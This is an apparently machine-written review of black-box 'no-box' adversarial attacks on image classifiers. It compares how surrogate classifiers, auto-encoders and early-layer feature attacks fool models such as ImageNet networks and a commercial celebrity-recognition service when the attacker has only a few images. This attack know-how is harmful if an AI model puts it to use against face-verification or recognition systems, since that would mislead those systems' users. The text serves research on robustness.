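# Black-box attacks with only a few test samples and no training data

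## What the attacker has and how success is measured

An image classifier is a program, now usually a deep neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "ostrich" or "police van". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. These errors matter when a label leads to a decision, as in traffic-sign recognition or face verification. Research on adversarial examples for deep networks goes back to 2014. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) counted 164 "black-box" attacks on image classifiers from the decade that followed. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot look inside the model.

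In the harshest black-box setting, the attacker cannot inspect or query the model, cannot obtain its training data, and has only a few sample images of the kind it handles. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, found that the usual methods fail in this setting. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, replied that they still work when the attacker targets a network's early layers. How far these findings conflict depends partly on definitions and units.

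Small changes to many pixels can add up to change a classifier's answer. For example, suppose a picture has four pixels with brightness 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A simple classifier adds the first and third values, subtracts the second and fourth, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise. The total is 0.2, so it answers "cat". Lowering the first and third pixels by 0.1 and raising the other two by 0.1 gives 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The total is now −0.2, so the answer changes to "dog". Each pixel changed by only 0.1, but the total fell by 0.4 because all four changes lowered it. A colour photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so much smaller changes to each value can add up to a large change in the total. The largest change allowed to any value, 0.1 in this example, is called the perturbation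 budget and written ε.

To choose those changes, the attacker had to know which pixels the classifier adds and which it subtracts. The levels of access below differ in how the attacker gets that knowledge or a substitute for it.

### Four levels of access

In the **white-box** setting, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its architecture and parameters. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the model's error and how steeply the error rises. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the whole gradient in a single pass.

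**Queries.** The attacker can submit images and see the model's outputs. If these include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly raising and lowering each pixel value and comparing the scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *ZOO* that one complete gradient for Inception-v3, a network with 268,203 input values, takes 536,406 evaluations. An attack may need hundreds of such gradients, so their method updates a small batch of pixels at a time.

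Real services often give the attacker less than that. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) defined three more restrictive cases, in which the attacker has few queries, sees only part of the scores, or sees only the label. They successfully attacked Google's commercial image classifier under such limits. Attackers who see only the label often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026). An operator can watch for such a stream of near-identical images.

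**Transfer from a surrogate trained on the same data.** An attacker who cannot query the target can still train or download a different model, the surrogate, compute adversarial examples on it, and try them on the target. This method relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples computed on one model to fool another. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) assumes complete access to the surrogate, no access to the target's parameters or gradients, and no queries during the attack.

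In most published tests of transfer attacks, the attacker has had a great deal of help. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, listed 18 well-known methods and found that most had been tested with surrogates that shared both training images and class labels with the target. In their view, this breaches the black-box assumption and makes the attacks look stronger than they are. A surrogate trained on the target's complete training set, called a full-data surrogate here, is still a useful benchmark for what an attacker could achieve with everything except the target itself.

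Chen and colleagues introduced the term **no-box** for an attacker who has some ordinary labelled images, knows nothing about the target and may not query it. They mentioned the setting but did not pursue it, and they set no limit on the number of images. Li and colleagues made it much stricter. Their attacker has neither a large training set nor any model already trained on one, and can gather at most tens of images from the same problem domain. Sun and colleagues then defined the setting formally. In their definition, the attacker has no access to the target's training data or outputs, and holds only some samples that the target would very probably classify correctly. They add that the samples must be few, because an attacker with as many images as the target's developers could train an equally good surrogate, which would make the ban on the training data pointless.

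The no-box attacker therefore has either a small surrogate of doubtful quality or a rule for altering images that needs no surrogate. Suya and colleagues separate the quality of the attacker's data (how closely it matches the target's) from its quantity, and they put attackers with only a handful of images, too few to train a decent model, in their own category. Their survey includes only two papers in which the attacker trains a surrogate on so little data from the target's own distribution and makes no queries.

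### How few is "a few"?

The papers differ on how many images the attacker has. Li and colleagues fitted each surrogate to at most 20 images from two classes, and also tried 10 and 2. Sun and colleagues normally used 1,000 images, and also tried 2, 10 and 10,000. Both worked mainly with ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs whose training set has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. A thousand images is less than 0.1% of that training set, or roughly one per class, but it is fifty times the limit in Li and colleagues' earlier paper.

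The two counts also differ in scope. Li and colleagues allowed 20 images per surrogate, and each surrogate serves to attack pictures from only its own two classes. They attacked 5,000 pictures from 500 classes, so they had to train many surrogates. The later team trained a single surrogate on 1,000 images and used it for every attack. The 20-image figure matters to an attacker who wants to alter one photograph, but attacking pictures of every class would take far more than 20 images under either scheme.

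### Following the gradient

Most of the attacks in this literature build on projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the original picture x, usually with a little random noise added, and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(xₜ), y ) ) )

Here f is the model on which the attacker computes the example, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient value, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small step α. The projection Π then brings any value that is more than ε from the original back within that limit. With ε at 0.1, a pixel that began at 0.50 must end between 0.40 and 0.60.

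One full-sized step would be enough for the four-pixel classifier, since the effect of each pixel never changes. In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the attacker takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient each time. The benchmark of transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses ten steps of 1.6/255 within a budget of 16/255.

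With full access, f is the target. With a surrogate, f is the surrogate, and the repeated steps can then fit that model too closely. In the same benchmark the iterative update without a random start fooled its own surrogate on 99.6% of images but a different network, VGG-16, on only 36.5%, even though both had learned from ImageNet. Three common variants try to reduce this overfitting:

- Momentum (MI) adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to the current one, which steadies the direction of the steps.
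- Input diversity (DI) randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing each gradient.
- Translation invariance (TI) blurs the gradient with a Gaussian filter, a cheap stand-in for averaging over shifted copies of the picture.

An attacker can replace a label-based loss with the distance between two images' activations in an inner layer, without changing the rest of the procedure.

### The size of the change, and whether people notice

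Some authors give the budget as a fraction of the full brightness range and others in steps out of 255, because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Multiplying the fraction by 255 converts it to steps. The bottom row of the table below comes from a study of human viewers in *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022).

| Fraction of range | Steps out of 255 | Where it appears |
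|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.5 | Main results of both no-box papers |
| 0.08 | 20.4 | Second setting in the 2020 no-box paper |
| 0.063 | 16 | Common practice for transfer attacks |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | Stricter setting in the 2022 no-box paper |
| 0.031 | 8 | Default in the study of human viewers |

The no-box results mainly use a budget about 60% larger than is usual for transfer attacks, and more than three times the smallest in the table. The half-steps matter slightly in practice, because a saved 8-bit image can hold a change of 25 steps but not 25.5. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, since several studies have tested unrounded values that such files would not contain.

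Authors often describe such changes as imperceptible. Liu and colleagues tested this by collecting about 30,000 judgements from computer science students on images from 20 attacks. When shown an original beside a version altered by one of the noise-type attacks (the family that includes PGD), the students reported a difference in 62.0% of pairs. They also reported one in 5.2% of pairs that were identical. When shown three unaltered pictures from the same collection instead of the original, they flagged 49.4% of the noise-altered images as suspicious, against 12.5% of untouched ones. The noise was harder to spot in detailed photographs such as ImageNet's than in simple images of digits. The averages probably understate how visible an ordinary 8/255 perturbation is, because they include attacks designed to make the smallest possible change, one of which viewers noticed in only 23.3% of pairs.

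The study did not go up to 0.1, but a change three times as large is unlikely to be harder to see. Li and colleagues report artefacts in some of their images at 0.1 that resemble moiré patterns, the wavy bands that appear when fine grids overlap. Sun and colleagues call their examples truly imperceptible at that budget, but they base this on a few sample pictures and did not test viewers, and the claim is hard to accept as it stands. The budget is also only a rough guide to visibility. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) points out that two examples under the same limit can differ substantially in visual quality.

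### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Both no-box papers report accuracy under attack, the share of attacked images that the target still labels correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The attacks are "untargeted", meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. Much of the transfer literature instead reports the attack success rate, which Wang and colleagues define as the share of adversarial examples that the target labels incorrectly. On the same set of images, the two figures add up to 100%.

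Counting every misclassification as a success overstates an attack's effect, because classifiers also make mistakes on clean images. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, seven target models correctly labelled an average of 66.99% of the unaltered images, so an attacker who did nothing would have a success rate of 33% by this measure. Against one of the seven, SENet, which labelled only 51.28% of the clean images correctly, the rate would be almost 50%. Many evaluations avoid the problem by attacking only images that the target originally classified correctly. Their success rates are not comparable with a figure obtained by subtracting accuracy under attack from 100.

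A rough conversion is to ask what share of the originally correct answers the attack destroyed. In the main experiment of Sun and colleagues, their no-box attack lowered average accuracy from 66.99% to 17.37%:

(66.99 − 17.37) / 66.99 ≈ 0.74

The attack removes about 74% of the correct answers, whereas subtracting the accuracy after the attack from 100 would give a success rate of nearly 83%. The 74% figure assumes that every image the model classifies correctly after the attack was also classified correctly before it. If the perturbation corrected a few earlier mistakes, the true loss is somewhat above 74%.

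The comparison between the two no-box papers depends on which clean accuracy is used as the baseline. Sun and colleagues print the 2020 method's accuracy under attack, an average of 29.29% over the same seven architectures, beneath their own clean accuracy of 66.99%. Measured against that baseline, the older method made 56% of correct answers wrong. But its figures came from a different selection of images, on which Li and colleagues had measured a clean accuracy of about 87% for those architectures. Against that baseline, the older method made about 66% of correct answers wrong, which reduces its apparent gap behind the newer method from 18 percentage points to 8.

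## The case that attacks fail without the training data

Transfer works only when the surrogate's gradients roughly agree with the target's. Suppose the attacker's surrogate for the earlier four-pixel classifier has the right signs for the first two pixels and the wrong signs for the last two. The attacker lowers the first pixel, raises the second and third, and lowers the fourth, which gives 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. The total is still 0.2 and the classifier still outputs "cat" because the helpful and unhelpful changes cancel out.

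The pessimistic argument is that two separately trained networks will be sensitive to the same changes only if both have learned real regularities in the pictures, which takes many examples. With only 20 colour photographs of 150,000 values each, even a simple weighted sum of the values can almost always sort them correctly, even if the labels are random. Many rules therefore fit the data equally well, and nothing makes the one that training finds resemble the rule the target uses. The attacker's surrogate classifies its own 20 pictures perfectly, but its gradients are close to arbitrary for anyone else's model.

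The core of this argument comes from Li and colleagues themselves, who write that supervised learning needs large-scale training to generalise and that an attacker in their setting must therefore first find another way to train a surrogate.

### Ordinary classifiers on 20 images

Standard VGG and ResNet networks trained on at most 20 labelled images from two classes quickly fitted those images but did badly on new ones. The usual remedies helped only a little: adding altered copies of the training images, dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). With these in place, the VGG networks labelled 68.49% of unseen images correctly and the ResNets 63.65%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

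The team then computed adversarial examples on the small regularised ResNets and tested them on eight ImageNet models, whose average accuracy on the clean pictures was 87.55%. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the examples lowered that average to 81.29%, so the models lost about 7% of their correct answers. Examples from a full-data surrogate, a ResNet-50 trained on the same 1.2 million images as the targets, lowered it to 36.26%, a loss of about 59%.

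Two further results fit the idea that the small classifiers' gradients were nearly arbitrary. Cutting the perturbation budget from 0.1 to 0.08 changed the targets' accuracy by only a third of a percentage point, to 81.64%, as one would expect if the perturbation's direction hardly mattered. Switching to TAP, an attack that works on a network's inner layers, lowered accuracy only to 77.39%. The team ran no control with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the small loss in accuracy came from the surrogate.

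### Auto-encoders on the same 20 images

Most of the paper, however, describes an attack that works. Li and colleagues kept the 20 images and replaced the classifier with an auto-encoder, a network in two halves. The encoder turns a picture into a compact code, and the decoder turns the code back into a picture. A plain auto-encoder learns to reproduce its input by minimising

Σᵢ ‖ Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − xᵢ ‖²

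where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all pixel values. One attraction of this task is the amount of information in it. Twenty labels from two classes amount to 20 yes-or-no facts, which a large network can simply memorise, whereas every picture to be redrawn supplies thousands of values to match. Examples computed on plain auto-encoders cut the targets' accuracy to 57.78%, although these surrogates never saw a label.

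A network can copy a picture without registering anything about what it shows, so the team looked for tasks that copying alone would not solve. For two of them, the attacker first scrambles the input:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖ Dec(Enc(T(xᵢ))) − xᵢ ‖²

Here n is the number of images and T is the scrambling. In the rotation task, T turns the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to return it upright. In the jigsaw task, T cuts the image into four tiles and shuffles them. Neither task uses labels, but both require some knowledge of the image's content, such as where a dog's legs go. Accuracy under attack fell to 45.35% with rotation and 46.04% with the jigsaw.

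The most successful task does use the labels. The attacker picks one picture from each class as its prototype, x⁽⁰⁾ and x⁽¹⁾, and trains the network to output the prototype of whichever class the input belongs to:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (1 − yᵢ) ‖ Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − x⁽⁰⁾ ‖² + yᵢ ‖ Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − x⁽¹⁾ ‖² ]

The label yᵢ is 0 or 1, so only one of the two terms counts for each picture. If the classes are cats and dogs, the network should turn every cat photograph into the same chosen cat and every dog photograph into the same chosen dog. To reach a low loss, it must separate the classes and also produce a whole picture. One encoder can feed several decoders, each with its own pair of prototypes, which gives the encoder more to learn from. The targets' accuracy fell to 33.94% with one decoder and to 31.26% with 20.

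An auto-encoder outputs a picture instead of class scores, so the attacker also needs a new loss to push against. The team defined one from distances between pictures:

L_adv = −log [ exp(−λ ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − x̃ᵢ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−λ ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − x̃ⱼ‖²) ]

The picture x̃ᵢ is what the network should produce for xᵢ, which is either its class prototype or, in the rotation and jigsaw tasks, the upright original. The sum in the denominator adds terms for pictures from the other class, and the team set the scaling factor λ to 1. Suppose there is one picture from the other class, and the output lies at squared distance 1 from the right picture and 3 from the wrong one. The fraction is then about 0.88 and the loss about 0.13. If a perturbation swaps the two distances, the fraction drops to about 0.12 and the loss rises to about 2.13. Raising the loss therefore moves the output away from its own class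 and towards the other.

The attacker takes 200 gradient steps on this loss, then 100 steps of the intermediate level attack (ILA). ILA searches for a perturbation that pushes the encoder's output as far as possible in the direction the first stage moved it.

The new loss matters less than the surrogate. When the team skipped the first stage and gave ILA an ordinary picture from another class as its guide, accuracy was 32.47%, barely worse than with the full procedure. With TAP in place of ILA, accuracy was 28.82%, the lowest average in the paper.

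| Surrogate | Training images | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 20 | 81.29% | 7% |
| Plain auto-encoder | 20 | 57.78% | 34% |
| Jigsaw | 20 | 46.04% | 47% |
| Rotation | 20 | 45.35% | 48% |
| Prototypes, 1 decoder | 20 | 33.94% | 61% |
| Prototypes, 20 decoders | 20 | 31.26% | 64% |
| Full-data ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 36.26% | 59% |

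The auto-encoder with 20 decoders beat the full-data surrogate on every target but one of the eight, ResNet-152, which is a close relative of the surrogate. A better attack on the full-data surrogate, a ResNet-50, would probably have done more damage. By the team's description, it received 300 plain iterative steps, which tend to overfit the surrogate, and no ILA stage. The result therefore doesn't show that 20 images are more useful than a million. At a budget of 0.08 the order reversed, with 43.11% for the auto-encoder and 39.24% for the full-data surrogate.

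Li and colleagues also helped their attacker by drawing the 20 images from ImageNet's validation set. The target models had not trained on that set, but it closely resembles their training data. The image under attack was always one of the 20.

### A commercial face recogniser

The team repeated the experiment on faces, using photographs of more than 400 people from the public Labeled Faces in the Wild collection. Each surrogate trained on 10 pictures of two people. The prototype task again worked best against FaceNet, an open-source face verification model, where it also did better than a surrogate trained on the full data. The jigsaw task failed, partly because shuffling the tiles destroys the structure of a face.

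They then sent their altered pictures to a celebrity recognition service run by the company Clarifai, which had identified all the unaltered faces correctly. At a budget of 0.1, its accuracy fell to 15.40%, close to the 14.29% for pictures made with ArcFace, a face model trained on millions of images. At 0.08 the gap was much wider, with 33.67% for the small surrogates and 21.85% for ArcFace. These figures describe the service in 2020, but they still count heavily against the pessimistic argument, because the attackers had neither the company's training data nor any control over how it built its model. They did have other photographs of the same people, which are easy to get for celebrities.

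### What exactly failed

The experiment therefore shows that one kind of surrogate, the ordinary classifier, fails at one very small size. Others have since described the finding more broadly. Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that earlier work found black-box attacks to fail when the target's training data and outputs are inaccessible, and they later attribute that claim to the 2020 paper. The claim is defensible as they use the term, because they describe that paper's auto-encoders as a replacement for black-box attacks instead of an example of one. Without that definition, readers will take the claim to mean that no attack works, although the 2020 paper reports cutting accuracy from 87.55% to 31.26%. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the original finding. It describes the existing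 no-box method as an attack that works, but not well enough and with too much training.

The results also weaken the argument's first premise, that a useful surrogate must generalise. If generalising means labelling new pictures correctly, it is only loosely related to attack strength. The prototype auto-encoders can classify pictures by checking which prototype the output most resembles, and they labelled 73.12% of unseen pictures correctly. That is less than ten percentage points better than the small ResNets, but the prototype auto-encoders' adversarial examples turned nine times as many correct answers into wrong ones. The plain auto-encoders had learned no classes, and their attacks were still far more effective than the classifiers'.

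The most accurate surrogate need not be the best one to attack from, even when training data is plentiful. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that attacks transferred better from surrogates whose training stopped early than from fully trained ones, and beat the best previous method by seven to ten percentage points. *Going Further* (2023) likewise describes the fully trained model as a suboptimal surrogate. These surrogates had the full training set, so the results are not direct evidence about attacks with only 20 images.

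The attacker seems to need a surrogate that responds to the same visual features as the target, regardless of how it then uses them. Sun and colleagues could therefore be right when they reply that a network's early layers are enough.

### Plenty of pictures, but not the target's

Another version of the pessimistic case concerns the source of the data. Suya and colleagues noted in 2023 that they knew of no attack designed for an attacker with plenty of data from a source that only partly matches the target's, although they considered this perhaps the most realistic situation. Outsiders can easily download pictures in bulk, but few can obtain a company's private collection.

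Jalwana and colleagues tested roughly this case in 2025. They argue that two networks trained well on the same data represent it similarly even if their parameters differ, and that this explains much of the transfer in published experiments. They expect networks trained on different pictures, or on different sets of classes, to represent even the shared classes differently. They present these claims as a lemma and a corollary but give no proof, supporting them instead with intuition and maps of the image regions a network relies on.

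They wrote a program that used the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to collect about 2 million pictures from Flickr, Google and similar services. They picked 25 classes for the surrogates and removed irrelevant pictures by hand, which left around 1,000 training images per class. They do not describe checking for photographs that also appear in ImageNet, so the two collections may overlap. The targets were three ready-made ImageNet models: ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2.

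They also used a generator, a network that turns random noise into a perturbation, rather than the gradient steps described so far. They trained it to fool the surrogates on many pictures, then tried its perturbations on the targets. They used six classes to train the generators and test the perturbations.

Attacks using surrogates that separated only two classes lowered the targets' accuracy by 10.66 to 20.51 percentage points. The smallest drop came from a large generator that always started from the same noise, and the largest from a smaller generator that drew new noise each time. These drops are modest for an attacker with about a thousand pictures per class, and they are the paper's best support for the view that attacks fail without the training data.

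In the later tables, however, attacking three two-class surrogates of different designs at once raised the drop to 33.63 points. Adding classes raised it further, as the next table shows. Its last column gives the drop when the surrogates were standard ImageNet models, which shared both training data and all 1,000 classes with the targets.

| Surrogates attacked together | 14 classes, scraped data | 24 classes, scraped data | 1,000 classes, target's data |
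|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

Jalwana and colleagues are right that shared data and labels inflate the results, but the table also shows that the inflation is small. Surrogates trained on 24 classes of scraped pictures let the attacker do 81% to 93% as much damage as the same combination of designs trained on the target's own data. The source of the pictures doesn't explain all of that gap, because the surrogates trained on the target's data also had 1,000 classes and far more images.

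The figures are somewhat inconsistent. The text mentions 25 classes but the tables have 24, and in the bottom row the drop shrinks as classes are added. The team gives no perturbation budget for these tests, so the drops cannot be compared directly with the no-box results at 0.1. The surrogates also include models related to each of the three targets, which an attacker facing an unknown model could not count on having.

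They then reversed the roles, using ImageNet models as surrogates and their own scraped-data models as targets. The average drop was 31.05 points for two-class targets, 37.97 for 14 classes and 49.91 for 25. They infer that two-class models are inherently more robust. Part of the difference, however, arises because random answers are right about half the time with two classes but only about once in 25 with 25 classes, so an attack can lower a 25-class model's accuracy much further.

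### How much does a mismatch in data cost?

*Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) examined the complaint about shared data before the 2025 paper did. It varied how many classes and training pictures the surrogate and target had in common, while keeping the size of both training sets fixed. On the two larger collections in its main tests, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, success rose with the share of common pictures, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. On the smaller CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.43, so attacks tended to do better with less in common. Results also varied more from run to run when the two models shared few classes. Overall, the mismatch made success hard to predict but did not rule it out. These tests used a budget of 0.3, three times that of the main no-box experiments.

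Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, ran a more realistic comparison. For each of three two-class tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they collected one set of pictures from Bing and another from Google. They then trained surrogates and targets with every combination of source, class balance and network design. In nearly 13,000 tests, network design mattered most. Attacks generally did better when surrogate and target shared a design, even if their pictures came from different search engines, and nearly failed when the designs differed. The source of the pictures had a smaller effect, which was hard to see in the cats-and-dogs task. However, both sets of pictures had passed the same manual checks, so pictures collected by two independent organisations might differ more.

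Commercial targets combine all these mismatches. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four cloud image services using surrogates trained on ten ImageNet classes with roughly 500 pictures each. The attacks transferred poorly on average, though some combinations of surrogate and attack succeeded consistently. So an attacker with thousands of suitable pictures can still do badly, for reasons that have little to do with overfitting to a few images.

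Having few classes may also explain part of the original failure. The small classifiers that left ImageNet models at 81.29% accuracy had only 20 training images, but they also had only two classes. The two-class surrogates of Jalwana and colleagues had around a thousand images per class, and most of them labelled at least 90% of new images correctly, yet each used alone lowered accuracy by no more than 20.51 points. Jalwana and colleagues suggest that a network with few classes to separate can rely on features of little general significance. Sun and colleagues used a classifier trained on 1,000 images, one per class. Attacking its output in the ordinary way lowered the average accuracy of seven targets by 17 to 26 points, from 66.99% to between 50.31% and 40.69%. The attacks and targets differ too much for a strict comparison, but one image from each of many classes seems to have served the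 attacker at least as well as a thousand from each of two, which is hard to explain if the number of images per class were the deciding factor.

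## The case that early layers are enough

An image network's early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and its later layers combine those responses into parts, objects and finally class scores. In their reply, Sun and colleagues argue that disturbing a picture's early features can change the network's final answer, and that early layers trained on a few images resemble those trained on millions. If both claims hold, a surrogate can misclassify almost everything and still be useful for creating attacks, because the attacker needs only its early layers.

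The four-pixel classifier, which adds the first and third pixels and subtracts the second and fourth, can be written as two layers. The early layer has two edge detectors, the first pixel minus the second and the third minus the fourth, and the final layer adds their outputs. For the picture 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, both edges are 0.1, so the total is 0.2 and the answer is "cat". The surrogate that failed earlier had the right signs for the first two pixels and the wrong signs for the last two, so it had the right edge detectors but subtracted the second edge instead of adding it.

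An attacker can ignore that faulty final layer. Suppose they have a dog picture with pixels 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, whose edges are both −0.1. Lowering the cat picture's first and third pixels by 0.1 and raising the other two by 0.1 gives 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, whose edges are also both −0.1. The target adds the two edges, gets −0.2 and outputs "dog", even though every pixel still differs from the dog picture's by 0.2.

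### Disturbing the early features

Write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ stands for the early layers and g for everything after them. If an altered picture x′ has exactly the same early features as another picture x_g, then g receives the same input for both and must give the same answer. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, turned this into an attack, which Sun and colleagues reuse. The attacker picks a "guide" image x_g from a different class and looks for

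x_adv = arg min d( φ(x_g), φ(x′) ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here d is a distance between two sets of features, and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. The attacker wants the picture within the perturbation budget whose features are closest to the guide's. Projected gradient descent can search for this picture if the attacker replaces the loss with d and subtracts each step instead of adding it, to shrink the distance.

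Sabour and colleagues worked mainly on the deep layers of Caffenet, an early ImageNet network. When they matched features near the output with a budget of 10/255, Caffenet gave the altered picture the guide's label in 95% of 100 pairs. Early features were much harder to match. In the second convolutional layer, a budget of 10/255 left the altered picture at 66% of the original distance from the guide, and 25/255 left it at 45%. Near the output, the same budgets left it at 12% and 5%.

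Early layers are hard to manipulate because they keep most of the picture. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) notes that they are largely invertible, meaning one can roughly reconstruct a picture from its early features. An ordinary photograph with the guide's early features would therefore look much like the guide. Adversarial noise can partly get around this. The same paper cites work in which such noise made any two images nearly identical in SIFT, a hand-designed set of low-level image features.

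At the main no-box experiments' budget of 25.5/255, an attacker can probably move the early features about halfway to the guide. The guarantee for an exact match doesn't apply there, so only experiments can show whether halfway is enough. An untargeted attack is easier, because the features only have to change enough that the rest of the network no longer assigns them to the original class.

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) give more direct evidence on early layers. They used no guide and looked for one perturbation v that would change a chosen hidden layer as much as possible across 64 images. For a small v, the change in layer i is roughly Jᵢ(x)v, where the matrix Jᵢ(x) measures how strongly each pixel value affects each feature, so they chose v to maximize the size of this product. They then added v to all 50,000 images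 in ImageNet's validation set, with a budget of 10/255.

Khrulkov and Oseledets changed 60% of VGG-19's answers by disturbing the end of its second block, and between 33% and 52% by disturbing each of the three layers just after it. On ResNet-50, disturbing the first convolution changed 44% of the answers, and disturbing the deeper layers they list changed 34% or 35%. The VGG-19 perturbation also changed 60% of VGG-16's answers and 47% of ResNet-50's, more than the perturbations computed on those two networks did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that edge-like noise disrupts all these networks because they all detect edges. The reported rates count any change of label, even when the original answer was wrong, but they leave little doubt that disturbing early features can change a network's answer.

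It is less clear that the early layers are the best place to attack. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) trained small classifiers to recognise each class from a network's features at various depths, then altered pictures so that their features resembled those of a chosen wrong class. The attacks transferred best when they used intermediate layers. VGG-19 misclassified 81.2% of the pictures altered using the best layer of DenseNet-121, against 48.6% for a momentum attack on the output. Attacks that aimed at one particular wrong label were also most successful around mid-depth, and Wang and colleagues likewise report that intermediate features worked better than the output for such attacks. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that layers before the peak have not yet formed the classes, while later layers are too specific to one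 model.

However, their surrogates were trained on all of ImageNet, and that may determine which layer is best. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018) proposes that different networks have similar features up to some depth and then diverge, and that the attacker should aim at the last layer before the divergence. If that is right, a surrogate trained on few images should diverge from the target at an earlier layer, and the best layer should be closer to the input.

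The best layer to attack also depends on how the model was trained. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) attacked vision transformers, a newer type of image network, at layer 1 for one pre-trained model (MAE) and at layer 8 for two others (DINO and AugReg). The paper suggests that recent models trained without labels are weakest in their early layers, but DINO, which it attacked at layer 8, was also trained without labels.

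### What a network can learn from one photograph

Sun and colleagues rely on earlier work on learning without labels to support their claim that a few images are enough to train early layers. In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) replaced ImageNet's 1.28 million training images with altered copies of a single picture. They cropped it at random, sometimes down to a thousandth of its area, then rescaled, rotated and flipped the pieces and changed their colours. They used three methods that need no labels to train AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, on these copies. One of the methods, DeepCluster, repeatedly sorts the images into groups by their current features and trains the network to predict each image's group.

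They then used a linear probe to measure what each layer had learned. The researcher freezes the network and trains a simple weighted sum of one layer's features to predict ImageNet's labels. The probe itself trains on the whole labelled training set, so its accuracy shows how much useful information the layer's features contain in an easily readable form. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for each layer, with DeepCluster in the three middle rows.

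| Training of the network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| One photograph, no labels | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| 1,000 images, no labels | 19.5 | 29.8 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 26.8 |
| 1.28 million images, no labels | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| 1.28 million images with labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

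Layer 1 learned as much from one photograph as from the whole of ImageNet, but the gap grows quickly in later layers. Random parameters already score reasonably well, so the improvement over them is a fairer measure. On that measure, one photograph gives 75% of the benefit of full labelled training in layer 2, 57% in layer 3 and only 19% in layer 5. Asano and colleagues claim in their abstract that one image teaches the first few layers as well as millions of labelled ones. Their own figures support this for layer 1, but layer 2 falls almost five percentage points short.

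Most of the improvement came from augmentation, the use of altered copies. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, a network trained on identical copies of one drawing scored 57.9% at its first layer, against 57.8% for random parameters. When the copies were varied with all the alterations, the score rose to 68.1%, slightly above the 66.5% of a network trained with labels on the full collection. Random rescaling helped more than any other alteration.

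Sun and colleagues instead use a residual network (ResNet) as their surrogate, trained mainly with labels and on many separate pictures. The first block of a ResNet follows an initial convolution and contains two more, so attacking it may reach deeper than the one layer where Asano and colleagues found full parity. The two designs differ too much to match layer for layer, but the probe results alone suggest that the surrogate would be close to the target, though not interchangeable with it.

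### Do similar probe scores mean similar weaknesses?

A probe measures only how useful the features are on clean pictures. For the attack to work, a change to a picture that moves the surrogate's features must also move the target's in a harmful direction.

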